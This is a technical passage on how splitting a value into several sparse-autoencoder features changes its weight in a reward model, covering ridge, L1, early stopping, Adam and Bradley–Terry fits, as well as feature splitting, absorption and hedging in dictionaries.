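Hierarchical weighting makes an objective's total weight depend less on how many attributes it has, but more on how the analyst groups the attributes. The Bochum tree has five main objectives: economic performance, environmental sustainability, security of supply, feasibility and quality of life on campus. Economic performance has three attributes and the others have two each. Feasibility consists of regulatory and technical burdens, and it gets 0.20 if the main objectives are weighted equally. If the analyst had made the two burdens separate main objectives, the same 11 attributes would be grouped under six main objectives, and the two burdens together would get 0.33.

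Most of the Bochum stakeholders considered economic performance the most important objective, and it also has the most attributes. This is weak evidence about splitting, because the branches are almost the same size and the stakeholders may simply care about costs.

The 61 cases provide some evidence that an item's place in the tree affects its weight. Costs had an average weight of 0.15 as a main objective and 0.10 as part of a broader one. This compares different projects, and analysts may be more likely to make costs a main objective when a lot of money is at stake. But the difference is consistent with the experiments in which the same objective got more weight when it was higher in the tree.

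Stakeholders' interests can also affect the number of attributes. *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies* (Marttunen, Haag and colleagues) lists reasons why value trees grow large. Ecologists and engineers have many indicators and may want to include them all, and stakeholders may ask for objectives that favour the option they prefer. A group that wants more weight for its concern has a reason to ask for more attributes under non-hierarchical weighting, but under hierarchical weighting it would do better to ask for a main objective of its own.

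A developer who groups a reward model's features by value before correcting their weights would likewise have to decide whether to count safety and privacy as one group or two.

### Hiding the attributes

Some analysts ask people to weight the main objectives before showing them the attributes. Marttunen and colleagues cite three projects, including one on removing pharmaceuticals from hospital wastewater, that used this order to stop people from giving too much weight to the more detailed branches. They don't report how much it changed the weights.

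Hiding the attributes should reduce the splitting bias, because people can't respond to the length of a list they haven't seen. But it can make the asymmetry bias worse. In the example with seven equally important attributes, someone who sees only the names of A and B can't know that B should get 2.5 times as much weight. Names such as "environmental sustainability" are also vague, and people may forget some of what they cover. For similar reasons, Marttunen and colleagues recommend working from the bottom up, so that people know the ranges of the attributes before they weight the main objectives, but they then also know how many attributes each objective has, which is a drawback.

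Huang and Brunelli propose comparing attributes across branches instead of comparing the main objectives. People first weight the attributes within each branch, then compare the most important attribute of each branch with those of the others (and, in one version, the least important ones too). A single calculation then finds the weights that best fit all the answers. This avoids questions about abstract objectives, where one answer can have a large effect. On the usual scale, changing an answer from 1 to 2 doubles the weight of every attribute in one branch relative to those in another. The method gives the right weights for both rows of the table if people answer accurately. When all seven attributes matter equally, people say that A's top attribute matters as much as B's, and B gets 0.71. When the two objectives matter equally, people say that A's top attribute matters 2.5 times as much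 as B's, and B gets 0.50.

However, someone in the second situation who calls the two attributes "about equal" out of habit would give B 0.71, which brings back the splitting bias. Huang and Brunelli's main worked example can't show how often this would happen, because all four of its branches have three attributes.

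## What the mathematics of fitting says about split features

The equal-share anchor relies on people seeing how many attributes they are weighting. It can't work the same way in a reward model, because the people whose judgements train the model never see its features. The number of features can still change a value's total weight, because training usually limits the size of coefficients, for example through a shrinkage penalty or a limited number of steps, and this affects split and unsplit values differently. Calculations without a named source were done for this reference.

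### Ridge penalties

Suppose a developer has 100 pairs of answers, each with a safe answer and an unsafe one, and a person has rated how much better the safe one is. For each pair, z is the difference in the safety feature's activation and y is the rating. The model predicts a rating of wz, and training looks for the coefficient w that minimises

½ Σ (y − wz)² + ½ λw²

The first term is the squared error over all the pairs. The second is the ridge penalty, and λ sets its strength. If s stands for Σz² and c for Σzy, the slope of the whole expression is sw − c + λw. It is zero at

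w = c / (s + λ)

If z and y are both 1 in every pair, s and c are both 100. Without a penalty, the coefficient is 1, which predicts every rating exactly. With λ = 100, it is 0.5.

Now suppose k copies replace the single feature. They all get the same coefficient w, so the model predicts kwz, and the slope for each copy is zero when ksw − c + λw = 0. Each coefficient is then c/(ks + λ), as the *Weatherwax Epstein Hastie Solution Manual*, a collection of worked answers to textbook exercises, also finds. The total weight is k times this:

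total weight of k copies = c / (s + λ/k)

Four copies get 0.2 each, so the total weight of safety rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

With k exclusive parts, each part is active in only 25 of the 100 pairs. Its sum of squares is s/k and its product with the target is c/k. Only one part is active at a time, so its coefficient is also the total weight:

total weight of k exclusive parts = (c/k) / (s/k + λ) = c / (s + kλ)

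For four parts this is 0.2, so the total weight has fallen by more than half.

The difference comes from the penalty for reaching a given total weight W. A single feature has a penalty of ½λW². Four copies can each have a weight of W/4, which reduces the total penalty to a quarter of that. Four exclusive parts each need the full W because no more than one applies to any case, so their total penalty is four times that of the single feature.

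| Ridge penalty λ | One feature | Four copies | Four exclusive parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.02 |

The total weight never goes above 1, the weight that fits the ratings best, however many copies there are. Copies only remove some of the shrinkage that other values still have. The distortion is in how much values count relative to each other. If style has a single feature with the same s and c, its weight is 0.5. Safety then counts 1.6 times as much as style when safety has four copies, and 0.4 times as much when safety is divided into four exclusive parts.

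At a fixed penalty, the coefficients of identical variables add up to more than one of them would have had alone, which is why safety's total here is 0.8 rather than 0.5. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, remarks that the two amounts are equal, and this is nearly true when λ is very small. A developer could bring safety's weight back to 0.5 by making the penalty four times as strong, but the same λ applies to style, so style's weight would fall to 0.2 and safety would count 2.5 times as much.

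### Unequal parts and nested features

In real data, exclusive parts are unlikely to be equally common. Suppose 60 of the 100 pairs are about fraud, 30 about insults, 9 about private data and 1 about bombs. With λ = 100, the four coefficients are 0.38, 0.23, 0.08 and 0.01. Although people cared equally about all four, the model gives almost no weight to bombs, the rarest and most dangerous case.

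Nested features give a milder result, in which a single split can raise a value's weight in some cases and lower it in others. A parent feature might be active in all 100 pairs and a child feature in the 25 that involve illegal acts. The parent's coefficient p and the child's coefficient q then satisfy 200p + 25q = 100 and 25p + 125q = 25, which give p = 0.49 and q = 0.10. Safety's total weight is 0.59 in the illegal cases and 0.49 in the others, although people rated them the same. The average is 0.51, close to the unsplit weight of 0.50.

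### When extra copies deserve more weight

Near copies can also contain more information than a single feature. Suppose each feature measures safety with an independent error as large as the real variation in safety. Without a penalty, the best coefficient for one feature is 0.5, since half of its variation is noise. With four features, the errors partly cancel, and the best coefficients add up to 1/(1 + 1/4), or 0.8.

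These numbers match those for ridge with exact copies because, as Hastie shows, adding random noise to the features has approximately the same effect as a ridge penalty. But in the noisy case the rise from 0.5 to 0.8 is a real improvement, because the model now measures safety better. To tell the two cases apart, a developer would have to check whether the four features together predict people's judgements on new pairs better than one does.

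### Rescaling the features

The penalty acts on coefficients, so its effect also depends on the size of the activations. Dividing the activations of k copies by √k removes the effect of duplication on a ridge fit. With four copies at half size, each gets a coefficient of 0.25 and contributes 0.125 to the reward, so the total weight is back to 0.5.

Exclusive parts have to be scaled up instead. Each part is active in a quarter of the pairs, so its root-mean-square size (the square root of its average squared activation) is half that of the original feature. Doubling the activations restores the original size. Each part then has a coefficient of 0.25 on an activation of 2, so the total weight is again 0.5.

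Under ridge, no single scaling rule returns both copies and exclusive parts to 0.5. If a developer scales every feature to the same root-mean-square size, exclusive parts return to 0.5, but copies were already that size and stay at 0.8. If the developer halves every safety feature instead, copies return to 0.5, but exclusive parts fall from 0.20 to 0.06. A copy has the same activations as a lone feature, so a rule based on one feature at a time scales both by the same amount.

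Rare features have the same problem in ordinary statistics. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, study features that are either 0 or 1. If such a feature is active in a share q of n cases, its variance is q − q², and without scaling or noise, ridge multiplies its true coefficient by

n(q − q²) / (n(q − q²) + λ)

With 1,000 cases and λ = 100, a feature that is active half the time keeps 71 per cent of its coefficient, while one that is active 1 per cent of the time keeps 9 per cent. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation makes the shrinkage equal, but it also makes the coefficients of rare features vary more from one sample to the next. The derivation assumes that features don't overlap statistically, so it applies to mutually exclusive parts but not to copies.

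Shrinking the weights of rare parts limits the effect of mistaken ratings. If only one pair in 100 is about bombs, that one rating may be a mistake. It should count for more if bombs and fraud are parts of the same value, since the other 99 pairs are then also evidence of how much people care about safety, but ordinary ridge cannot use this information.

### The absolute-value penalty

Many statisticians use an absolute-value penalty, also called L1 or the lasso, which replaces ½λw² with λ|w|. It sets small coefficients to exactly zero, so it is attractive for anyone who wants a short list of features. In the running example, the coefficient of a single feature is

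w = (c − λ) / s, or zero if λ is larger than c

With λ = 20, this is 0.8.

Adding copies of a feature doesn't change this total. A total weight of 0.8 has the same penalty whether one copy has all of it or four copies have 0.2 each. The solution manual shows that any division between two copies is equally good as long as both coefficients have the same sign. The individual coefficients are arbitrary, so one copy may have a coefficient of 0.8 while three others that respond to the same answers have zero.

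Exclusive parts still lose weight. Each part has a coefficient of (c/k − λ)/(s/k), which equals (c − kλ)/s. With four parts and λ = 20, safety has a weight of 0.2. At λ = 25 its weight is zero, while a single safety feature would still have a weight of 0.75.

Larsson and Wallin find that scaling by the variance, instead of the standard deviation, removes the effect of rarity under the L1 penalty. Copying a feature doesn't change the total weight under this rule either, so the total is 0.8 for one feature, four copies or four exclusive parts. The rule works because the penalty then depends on how much the value contributes to the reward over all the pairs, however many features represent it. By the same calculation, the nested example becomes neutral, with the child's coefficient at zero.

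This result assumes that activations are either 0 or 1 and that all of a value's coefficients have the same sign. A feature that is active in only a few pairs also gets a very large scaling factor, so a chance pattern in those pairs can give it a substantial coefficient. For the elastic net, which combines the two penalties, Larsson and Wallin show that no scaling of the features removes the effect of rarity, and they adjust the penalty on each feature instead.

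### Training without a penalty

In the running example, copies make no difference if there is no penalty and training runs long enough. The squared error depends only on the sum of their coefficients, and the best sum is c/s, which is 1. Exclusive parts also get a coefficient of 1 each.

This holds only if the data determine how much safety matters. Suppose the safe answer is also the better written one in four pairs, and people rate it 1 point higher each time. Any weights for safety and style that add up to 1 fit these ratings perfectly. Hastie discusses the general case, in which there are more coefficients than observations and infinitely many perfect solutions. Gradient descent repeatedly moves each coefficient in proportion to the slope of the loss. If it starts from zero, it converges to the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

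This gives safety and style weights of 0.5 each when both have one feature. If safety has four copies, all five coefficients are 0.2, so safety gets 0.8 and style gets 0.2. If safety has four exclusive parts, one for each pair, safety gets 0.2 and style gets 0.8. These three weights for safety are the same as with ridge, even though this example has no penalty.

Reward models built on dictionaries may often be trained on data that can't determine every coefficient separately. For example, Zhang and colleagues trained SARM on about 80,000 pairs, with a dictionary of more than 60,000 features. Many of these features are probably active in only a few pairs, and others may nearly always occur together.

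### Stopping early

Developers rarely train a reward model until its coefficients stop changing. If gradient descent starts from zero and takes very small steps, the coefficient of a single feature after training time t is

w(t) = (c/s)(1 − e⁻ˢᵗ)

If a feature is duplicated into k copies, each copy's weight at first changes as fast as a single feature's would, so their total weight changes k times as fast and st in the formula becomes kst. If the feature is instead split into k mutually exclusive parts, each part's weight is fitted on only 1/k of the pairs, so st becomes st/k.

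At st = 0.5, a single feature has reached 39 per cent of its final weight, four copies 86 per cent, and four exclusive parts 12 per cent. By st = 5, the single feature and the four copies have both passed 99 per cent, but the exclusive parts have reached only 71 per cent. Copies therefore matter mainly in short training runs, while exclusive parts need a long run to catch up.

Stopping training early shrinks coefficients much as ridge does. In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) compare the early-stopping shrinkage factor, 1 − e⁻ˢᵗ, with the ridge factor, s/(s + λ), and match them by setting t = 1/λ. In the running example with λ = 100, early stopping gives total weights of 0.63 for one feature, 0.98 for four copies and 0.22 for four exclusive parts, compared with 0.50, 0.80 and 0.20 under ridge. They also prove that, with this match,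 the expected squared error of the early-stopped coefficients is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge. A developer who reports no shrinkage penalty may therefore still have shrunk the coefficients in much the same way by stopping early.

### Adam and similar optimisers

Most developers train language models with Adam or a close relative instead of plain gradient descent. Adam keeps a running average of the gradient (the slope of the loss) for each coefficient and divides it by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. Steep and gentle slopes therefore lead to steps of similar length. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) shows that if Adam uses all the data at every step, each coefficient moves by approximately the step size in the direction that lowers the loss.

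Under full-data Adam, the total weight of k copies still grows k times as fast as the weight of a single feature. If a short run moves a single coefficient from 0 to 0.2, it also moves each of four copies to 0.2, for a total weight of 0.8. Exclusive parts behave differently than they do under gradient descent. Each of four parts also moves to 0.2, even though it has only a quarter of the pairs. Because only one part is active at a time, the total weight is 0.2, the same as for one feature. This holds as long as the pairs for each part consistently favour the safe answer.

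In practice, each step uses a small batch of pairs. If a batch contains a single pair, a part that is active in a quarter of the pairs has a gradient of zero in most steps. Its average gradient is a quarter of the single feature's, but its root-mean-square gradient is half, so the part moves half as fast. In general, k exclusive parts each learn at 1/√k of the single feature's speed. Baek and colleagues derive a formula for batches of one with the same square-root pattern, but their proof assumes that every feature is non-zero in every example, which is not true of dictionary features.

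Larger batches restore most of the lost speed, except for very rare features. With SARM's batches of 512 pairs, a feature active in 1 per cent of pairs moves at about 92 per cent of full speed, and one active in 0.01 per cent moves at about 22 per cent, if every active pair pushes the coefficient equally hard in the same direction. People's choices are noisier than this, so the real speeds are probably lower, especially for rare features.

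SARM's training run was also short, with three passes over 80,000 pairs in batches of 512, or about 470 steps, at a learning rate of 0.000004. If Zhang and colleagues trained the reward with Adam, as they did the autoencoder, and the coefficients started near zero, no coefficient could have moved much further than 470 × 0.000004, or about 0.0019. The coefficients they report are of similar size, such as 0.000801 for a feature about calculations and programming. This suggests that the number of steps limited the coefficients, in which case a value with several copies would have had an advantage. The evidence is indirect, partly because training changed the layers of the language model below the autoencoder, so the activations could grow or shrink as well.

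### From squared loss to Bradley–Terry

The ridge-penalty argument also holds, almost unchanged, when a reward model learns from choices instead of ratings. Copies affect the Bradley–Terry loss only through their total weight. Fitting k copies with a penalty λ gives the same total as fitting one feature with a penalty λ/k. Fitting k exclusive parts is equivalent to fitting one feature with a penalty kλ, provided the parts are equally common and people choose the safe answer equally often in each. A weaker penalty always leads to a larger weight, so copies still increase the value's weight and exclusive parts still reduce it.

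Only the size of the effect changes, and it no longer has a simple formula. Suppose people choose the safe answer in 300 of 400 pairs. Without a penalty, the weight of safety is 1.10, which gives the safe answer a 75 per cent chance of being chosen. With a penalty of λ = 100, the weight W for one feature solves 300 − 400σ(W) = 100W. The coefficient of W on the right becomes 25 for four copies and 400 for four exclusive parts.

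| Representation of safety | Total weight | Predicted chance that people choose the safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 0.51 | 62% |
| Four copies | 0.84 | 70% |
| Four exclusive parts | 0.20 | 55% |

The results on early stopping also carry over in direction. The combined weight on k copies of a feature starts out growing k times as fast as the weight on a single feature, although the gradient now shrinks differently as the model's predictions improve.

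At full convergence, however, the best coefficient is infinite if people choose the safe answer every time, because a larger coefficient always lowers the loss. Hastie notes that a small ridge penalty solves this problem. Without one, the coefficients keep growing, and their ratio is what matters.

That ratio depends on the optimiser. A model's margin is the smallest lead it gives the chosen answer in any pair, divided by the size of its coefficients. Gradient descent moves towards the largest Euclidean margin, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam moves towards the largest max-norm margin, where size is the largest absolute value of any coefficient. The consequences below are for the four pairs in which the safe answer was also the better written one, assuming people always choose that answer.

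| Representation of safety | Safety's share of the lead, gradient descent | Safety's share of the lead, full-data Adam |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Four copies | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Four exclusive parts | 0.20 | 0.50 |

So even endless training doesn't remove the effect of copies here, and Adam is again neutral for exclusive parts.

The proof about Adam leaves out ε, a small constant added to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. With ε included, Adam eventually behaves like gradient descent, because the gradients become small compared with ε. Fan and Szepesvári (2026) calculate how long this takes in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*. If the step size falls with the square root of the number of steps, the change happens after a time that grows with the square of log(1/ε). At that point the model is still close to the largest max-norm margin. The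 time it needs to come close to the largest Euclidean margin grows as a power of 1/ε. A common default for ε is 0.00000001, so a run of a few hundred steps is unlikely to come close to the largest Euclidean margin.

These results also assume that every step uses all the data. In an experiment with ten random data points in 50 dimensions, Baek and colleagues found that full-data Adam approached the max-norm solution, while Adam with one example per step settled on a solution closer to the Euclidean one. The neutral result for exclusive parts is therefore less certain than the inflation from copies, which occurs under both kinds of margin.

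### What independent priors assume

Ridge also has a Bayesian interpretation, which starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the coefficients before seeing any data. Hastie shows that if the prior is a normal distribution centered on zero, the ridge estimates are the mean of that distribution after it is updated on the data. The penalty λ equals the variance of the noise in the ratings divided by the variance of the prior, so a strong penalty corresponds to a prior belief that the coefficients are small.

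Ordinary ridge puts an independent prior on each feature's coefficient. If each coefficient has a standard deviation of τ, the sum of k coefficients has a standard deviation of τ√k. With four copies of safety and one style feature, a total weight of 2τ for safety is therefore no more surprising under this prior than a weight of τ for style, even though nobody decided that safety was likely to matter twice as much.

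For exclusive parts, the total weight in any one case has the usual spread of τ, but its average over the k kinds of case has a spread of only τ/√k. Using independent priors means assuming that how much people care about fraud is unrelated to how much they care about bombs. This is a poor assumption if all the parts belong to one value, and it explains why the model learns so slowly from the combined evidence.

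Statisticians have found similar effects when they add predictors to a model. *Intuitive Joint Priors for Bayesian Linear Multilevel Models* (2022) looks at R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a model explains. When each coefficient has an independent normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, usually considered a cautious choice, the implied prior for R² concentrates near 1 as the number of predictors grows. If the predictors are standardised and uncorrelated and the noise variance is 1, five predictors have an expected contribution of about 5 units of variance and thirty have one of about 30, which correspond to R² values of roughly 0.83 and 0.97 before anyone has looked at the data.

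Riha, Lindgren and colleagues (2026), in *To select or not to select*, recommend priors that keep a model's overall predictions stable as it grows. In their simulations, large models with such priors usually predicted new data at least as well as smaller selected models. But stable overall predictions don't guarantee a stable weight for each value. If a prior fixes the total variance and divides it evenly among five independent coefficients, four of which belong to safety, safety gets four-fifths of the prior variance. This closely resembles the equal-share anchor in people.

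A prior over which features to include can also favour copies. If each feature has an independent 50 per cent chance of being in the model, a value with one feature has a 50 per cent chance of being represented, and a value with four copies has a 94 per cent chance. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2018) discusses dilution priors, which assign a probability to a cluster of similar predictors and then divide it among them. This treats the cluster like a single predictor. But each copy then has a lower probability, so a rule that keeps only features with a probability above one half can drop every copy of a value that matters.

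### Results by training rule

The table gives the total weight of safety under each training rule, using the 100 rated pairs from the running example unless noted. Which column applies to a real reward model depends on the kinds of split its dictionary produces.

| Training rule | One feature | Four copies | Four exclusive parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, full convergence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
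| No penalty, gradient descent, safety always coincides with style (four pairs) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Ridge, λ = 100 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Ridge, every feature scaled to the same root-mean-square size | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Ridge, activations of split features divided by √4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| L1, λ = 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| L1, every feature scaled by its variance | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
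| Gradient descent stopped at st = 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Adam on all pairs, stopped early | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Adam on one pair at a time, stopped early | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Bradley–Terry with ridge, λ = 100 (400 choices) | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.20 |

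## How dictionary size changes the number of features per concept

With a shrinkage penalty or a short training run, splitting a value into copies tends to raise its weight in a reward model, while splitting it into exclusive parts tends to lower it. Whether a value has copies or exclusive parts depends on the dictionary, which researchers usually train before anyone fits a reward to it. They choose its width, or number of features. A wider dictionary often has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature, which is called feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) includes an early example from Bricken and colleagues (2023). A small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer files as ordinary characters, and a larger dictionary had three, for letters, digits and encoded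 text.

### Why sparsity favours narrow features

Training a sparse autoencoder balances accurate reconstruction against a small number of active features. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) uses a toy model to show how favoring fewer active features leads to splitting. In it, a language model's internal activity contains two yes/no signals, A and B, each with its own direction, and a text can have neither, either or both.

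One possible dictionary has a feature for A and a feature for B, and both are active when a text has both signals. Another dictionary has three features that are never active together: A without B, B without A, and A with B. The direction of the third feature is the sum of the other two directions. Both dictionaries reconstruct every text perfectly. If A occurs in a share p(A) of texts, B in a share p(B), and both together in a share p(A and B), the average number of active features per text is

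two features: p(A) + p(B)

three exclusive features: p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B)

The second dictionary is therefore sparser if A and B ever occur together. Suppose A means an answer turns down a request and B means the request is about fraud. The first dictionary has one feature for refusal, which the second splits into two mutually exclusive features, one for refusals about fraud and one for all other refusals.

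The result is similar if training penalises the sum of the activations instead of the number of active features. If the directions for A and B are at right angles and every direction has length 1, a text with both signals needs two activations of 1 in the first dictionary, but only one activation of 1.41 in the second. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) applies this argument to any text that activates two features. In a wide enough dictionary, splitting can continue until every distinct direction in the data has its own feature.

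Fewer active features don't always give a simpler description. Ayonrinde and colleagues also calculate the description length, the number of bits needed to record which features are active in each text. The table uses their formulas for a case where A and B each occur in 10 per cent of texts.

| Texts with both signals | Dictionary | Average number of active features | Bits per text |
|---|---|---|---|
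| 1% (A and B are independent) | Two features | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 1% (A and B are independent) | Three exclusive features | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 8% (A and B usually occur together) | Two features | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 8% (A and B usually occur together) | Three exclusive features | 0.12 | 0.69 |

Splitting shortens the description only if the two signals occur together in more than about 2.5 per cent of texts. Ordinary training has no penalty for the extra feature, so it favours the split in both cases. At the extreme, a dictionary could have a separate feature for every possible text, with only one active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues estimate that for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, this would take 13,993 bits per token (a word or part of a word), compared with 1,405 for a typical dictionary of 25,000 features.

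Splitting can also happen when the data have no finer structure. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a test by Makelov and colleagues in which all the data came from two round clusters. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 features had a lower combined error and penalty than the best dictionary with two. Finding many features for safety is therefore weak evidence that the language model itself distinguishes many kinds of safety.

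### What a wider dictionary adds

Some of the extra features in a wider dictionary represent concepts that the narrower one missed. To distinguish these from split features, Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. They compared the features' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They then added features from a wider dictionary to a narrower one, which they call stitching.

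Adding features from the wider dictionary to the narrower one mostly improved the reconstruction when their similarity to every feature already there was below 0.7, so these features contained new information. Features with a similarity above 0.7 to at least one existing feature mostly made the reconstruction worse, because the combined dictionary counted the same information twice. To avoid this, the researchers had to remove the similar features from the narrower dictionary when adding the new ones.

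Doubling the width from 768 to 1,536 produced 657 features below the threshold, or 43 per cent of the wider dictionary. One of them, which responded to the phrase "make sure", had no counterpart in the narrower dictionary. Adding all 657 reduced the reconstruction error by almost 10 per cent. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, cite the study as finding that only a third of the features in a doubled dictionary represent new concepts. This is close to the 35 per cent given in an earlier post by Bussmann and Leask, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, although that post also counts 657 new features for this doubling.

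The exact share depends on the threshold, which the post describes as somewhat arbitrary. The researchers used 0.4 instead for a newer model, Google's Gemma 2 2B. But chance differences between training runs can't explain most of the new features, because when Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size, 94 per cent of the features had a match above 0.7.

The other 57 per cent of the doubled dictionary includes both split features and features that hardly changed. Some splits appear only at much greater widths. In the comments on the post, its authors describe a weekday feature in the dictionary of 768 that split into separate features for Monday, Tuesday and so on in the dictionary of 49,152. The wider dictionary also had features that covered several days.

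If a wider dictionary gives safety more features, only the ones that cover new cases are a good reason for safety's weight to change.

Wide dictionaries also combine several concepts in one feature. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 dictionary to express each direction as a sum of simpler parts. Using 2,304 parts in total and about four per feature, it explained 55 per cent of the variation in the directions. A feature for Albert Einstein consisted of parts for science, famous people and Germany, among others. In a reward model, a feature for polite refusals would belong to both safety and style, so anyone adding up the weight of safety would have to decide how much of that feature's coefficient to include.

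### Absorption

A general feature sometimes remains in a wide dictionary but stops responding to some of the cases it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this "feature absorption". In a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, they found a feature that responds to words starting with S but not to "short", which activates a feature for that particular word instead.

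The direction of the "short" feature contains some of the signal that a word starts with S. The feature's direction is only about a fifth as similar to that signal as the general feature's, but its activation on "short" is about five times as large, so it contributes a similar amount of the signal. When the researchers switched off the "short" feature, the model became much less able to name the word's first letter. Switching it off had no significant effect once they had removed the S signal from its direction.

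Absorption makes the dictionary sparser without reducing reconstruction accuracy. In one of the paper's simulations, a parent signal occurs in 25 per cent of cases and a child signal in 5 per cent, always with the parent. If each signal had its own feature, an average of 0.30 features would be active at a time. If the parent feature is inactive whenever the child feature is active, and the child feature's direction includes the parent's, the average falls to 0.25. The autoencoder learned this second solution. When all the signals were independent, it recovered each one correctly.

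In a reward model, the parent feature might be for refusing harmful requests and the child feature for refusing to help with fraud. A developer might give the general feature a coefficient of 2 and leave the fraud feature at 0. If the general feature covered every refusal, this would treat fraud refusals like any other. After absorption, the general feature doesn't fire on fraud refusals, so they would get no credit.

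Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Shi, Li and colleagues report that the average absorption rate reached about 0.35 and increased with width and sparsity. They caution that the tests on real language models covered only first letters, and that the rate depends on hand-set thresholds.

### Hedging

A narrow dictionary has less room for splitting and absorption, but its features tend to mix concepts. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows this with an autoencoder that has one feature for two signals. The second signal occurs only when the first does, and in a fifth of those cases. The feature should represent only the first signal, but the direction it learned also contained about a quarter as much of the second. This happens because training penalises squared reconstruction error,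 which is lower when the feature reconstructs both signals imperfectly than when it reconstructs one perfectly.

If the second signal occurred less often when the first was present, the feature included a negative amount of the second signal. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't fix this, although it could stop a feature from mixing two signals that were only loosely associated.

To measure hedging in real dictionaries, the researchers added 64 features to an existing dictionary, continued training, and measured how far the old features moved along the directions of the new ones. They tested dictionary widths from 128 to 65,536 on Gemma 2 2B. Every dictionary showed some hedging, but it was much greater at widths of 4,096 and below.

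If refusals in the training text usually come with an apology, a small dictionary's only safety feature might also contain some of the signal for apologies. A positive coefficient on that feature would then reward apologies too. If safe answers are rarely funny, the same coefficient might penalise jokes. This complicates any comparison of weights before and after the feature splits, because the original feature may not have measured safety accurately.

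### Copies, exclusive parts or overlap

Theory suggests that the features a concept splits into should mostly be mutually exclusive. Dorrell derives conditions for an optimal dictionary with an absolute-value penalty. One is that a feature can't be active only when another feature is, unless the two have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore can't have both a feature for all dogs and a feature for Labradors. It can have mutually exclusive features, either one for each breed (splitting) or one for Labradors and another for all other dogs (absorption).

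Exact copies of a feature have no advantage in training. If the dictionary allows a fixed number of active features, two copies take up two places but represent no more than one feature would. Under an absolute-value penalty, two copies at half strength receive the same penalty as a single feature. Near copies are still possible, because the theory allows features that are often active together, as long as each is sometimes strongly active without the other.

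Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of features in a GPT-2 dictionary and found none that broke the condition. This rules out strict parent–child pairs among those features, but they could still overlap.

Direct measurements of which features are active together give a mixed picture:

- Chanin and colleagues found two features for words starting with L, one for the capital letter and one for the lower-case letter. These are exclusive parts.
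- In another GPT-2 example from Makelov and colleagues, which Shi, Li and colleagues describe, a yes/no fact about the position of a name in a sentence was spread over at least ten features. They were active on small and mostly separate sets of prompts.
- The survey also describes a study by Bhalla and colleagues of concepts such as colours, days and years in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta. Dictionaries covered these concepts with many more features than they needed, which suggests redundant, overlapping coverage.
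- O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied dictionaries for the abstracts of scientific papers. For astronomy papers, narrow features were active together with a broader parent feature about 7 to 12 times as often as with one another. For computer science papers, the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5.

The high ratios in the astronomy dictionaries are partly a result of the method, because O'Neill and colleagues built each family from features that are often active together and made the most frequent one the parent. The low ratios are more informative. In the largest computer science dictionary, the narrow features were active with one another almost as often as with their parent, so they were far from mutually exclusive.

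The usual test for splitting does not detect copies. Researchers train a simple classifier to detect a concept from its best feature, then add more features one at a time. As *Tree SAE* (2026) describes, they count a split if an added feature raises the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, by more than 0.03. A feature for capital L passes because it detects words that the lower-case feature misses. An exact copy would never pass because it adds no information, so a concept with ten copies of the same feature would count as unsplit.

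Features that are never active together in one kind of text may also overlap in another. When Dorrell applied the GPT-2 dictionary to French and German Wikipedia and to computer code, some pairs broke the condition, mostly because one feature was active only when another was. For example, a feature for French loan words was rarely active in English, but on French Wikipedia it was active whenever a certain grammatical feature was. The same could happen when a developer trains a dictionary on web pages and then uses it to score a chatbot's answers.

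These dictionaries usually process one token at a time, but a reward model scores the whole answer, so the way it combines activations across tokens also matters. One feature might respond to "I'm sorry" and another to "I can't help with that". They are never active on the same token, but most refusals will include both phrases, so the two features will behave like copies if the developer adds up the activations over the answer. O'Neill and colleagues' dictionaries processed whole abstracts, which may be one reason their narrow features overlapped so much.

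None of these studies measured how often features for a value such as safety or honesty are active together. Judging by the features for letters, names and paper topics, a value's features probably overlap somewhat but are usually not active on the same token. If the reward model reads a single token, finer splitting would then lower the value's weight under an ordinary ridge penalty more often than it would raise it. If the model adds up activations over a whole answer, overlap is more likely, and splitting could raise the weight instead.

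### What decides how finely a value is split

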